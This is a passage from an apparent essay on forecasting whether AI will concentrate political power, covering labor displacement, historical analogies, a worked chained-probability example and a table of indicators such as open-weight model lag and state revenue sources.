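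The reply also does not address the specific reason for thinking AI might be different. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* observes that when machines replaced muscle, people turned to work that used their brains, and asks what they will turn to if machines replace brains too. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors had displaced from farms. But workers, unlike horses, can vote, so the political outcome could be quite different even if the economic comparison proves correct.

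The historical cases remain fairly good evidence for forecasts about speech, surveillance and access to information, because they all concern who can send, read or block messages, and AI companies can do all three. Oil states are a better guide to what happens when governments stop relying on taxpayers. Orwell's argument applies more directly to forecasts about force than it did to printing or radio, because he was writing about weapons. Even the expensive tanks and bombers he described needed crews, so an expensive weapon that needed no crew would favor governments more than any he considered.

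### How to use the record in a forecast

A forecaster can take the conditions that mattered in the past and predict what should follow if they hold. For example, no single government or company will easily decide what most people can ask an AI if open-weight models stay within six months of the best public ones, people can lawfully run them, and several independent companies rent out the necessary chips. The history of printing and encryption supports that forecast. It is much less useful for predicting whether governments will still need their citizens' work. Staffing and tax revenue are better guides to that.

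Long forecasts are easier to assess when each step has its own probability, on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. One chain might run as follows: AI becomes able to do most administrative and police work, governments replace most of those staff, no institution preserves a human's power to refuse orders, and leaders use their new freedom against the public. If each step has a 70 percent chance, the chance of the whole chain is:

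0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

If the first two steps happen, the estimate rises to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and a coup could lead to the same result by another route. But separating the steps shows which probability each piece of news should change. A more capable model mainly affects the first step, while a law that requires a person to approve every arrest affects the third.

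The table lists signs that anyone can track. The revenue measure comes from Drago and Laine, who suggest watching whether governments' income begins to resemble that of oil states.

| Sign | Recent position | Change that would favor concentration | Change that would favor dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | About three months in December 2026, by Raschka's measure | A lag of a year or more | A lag that stays at a few months or shrinks |
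| Cost of running a model | Falling about 13-fold a year for a given level of performance, by Roodman's estimate | Prices stop falling, or the best open models outgrow hardware that small organizations can rent | Ordinary computers can run models close to the frontier |
| Licensing rules | The US restricts chip exports, and China has proposed controls on some AI technology | Governments require permission to publish or run open models | Rules guarantee rivals equal access to compute |
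| Human staff in government | Police forces and armies still consist mostly of people | Units can arrest or attack without anyone able to refuse | Laws keep a person responsible for arrests, prosecutions and the use of force |
| Sources of state revenue | Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022 | A few AI companies supply a large and growing share | Taxes on many people's earnings remain the main source |

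Makrehchi proposes broader tests, including whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and whether schools, courts and labor markets adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. These outcomes are harder to measure but would help distinguish Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast from Hammond's.

Some of the signs could mislead. The open-weight lag leaves out private models, and staff numbers may not show which jobs matter most. A government could replace thousands of clerks by automating parking fines without becoming much more dangerous, but automating a small presidential guard may remove the people best placed to stop a coup.
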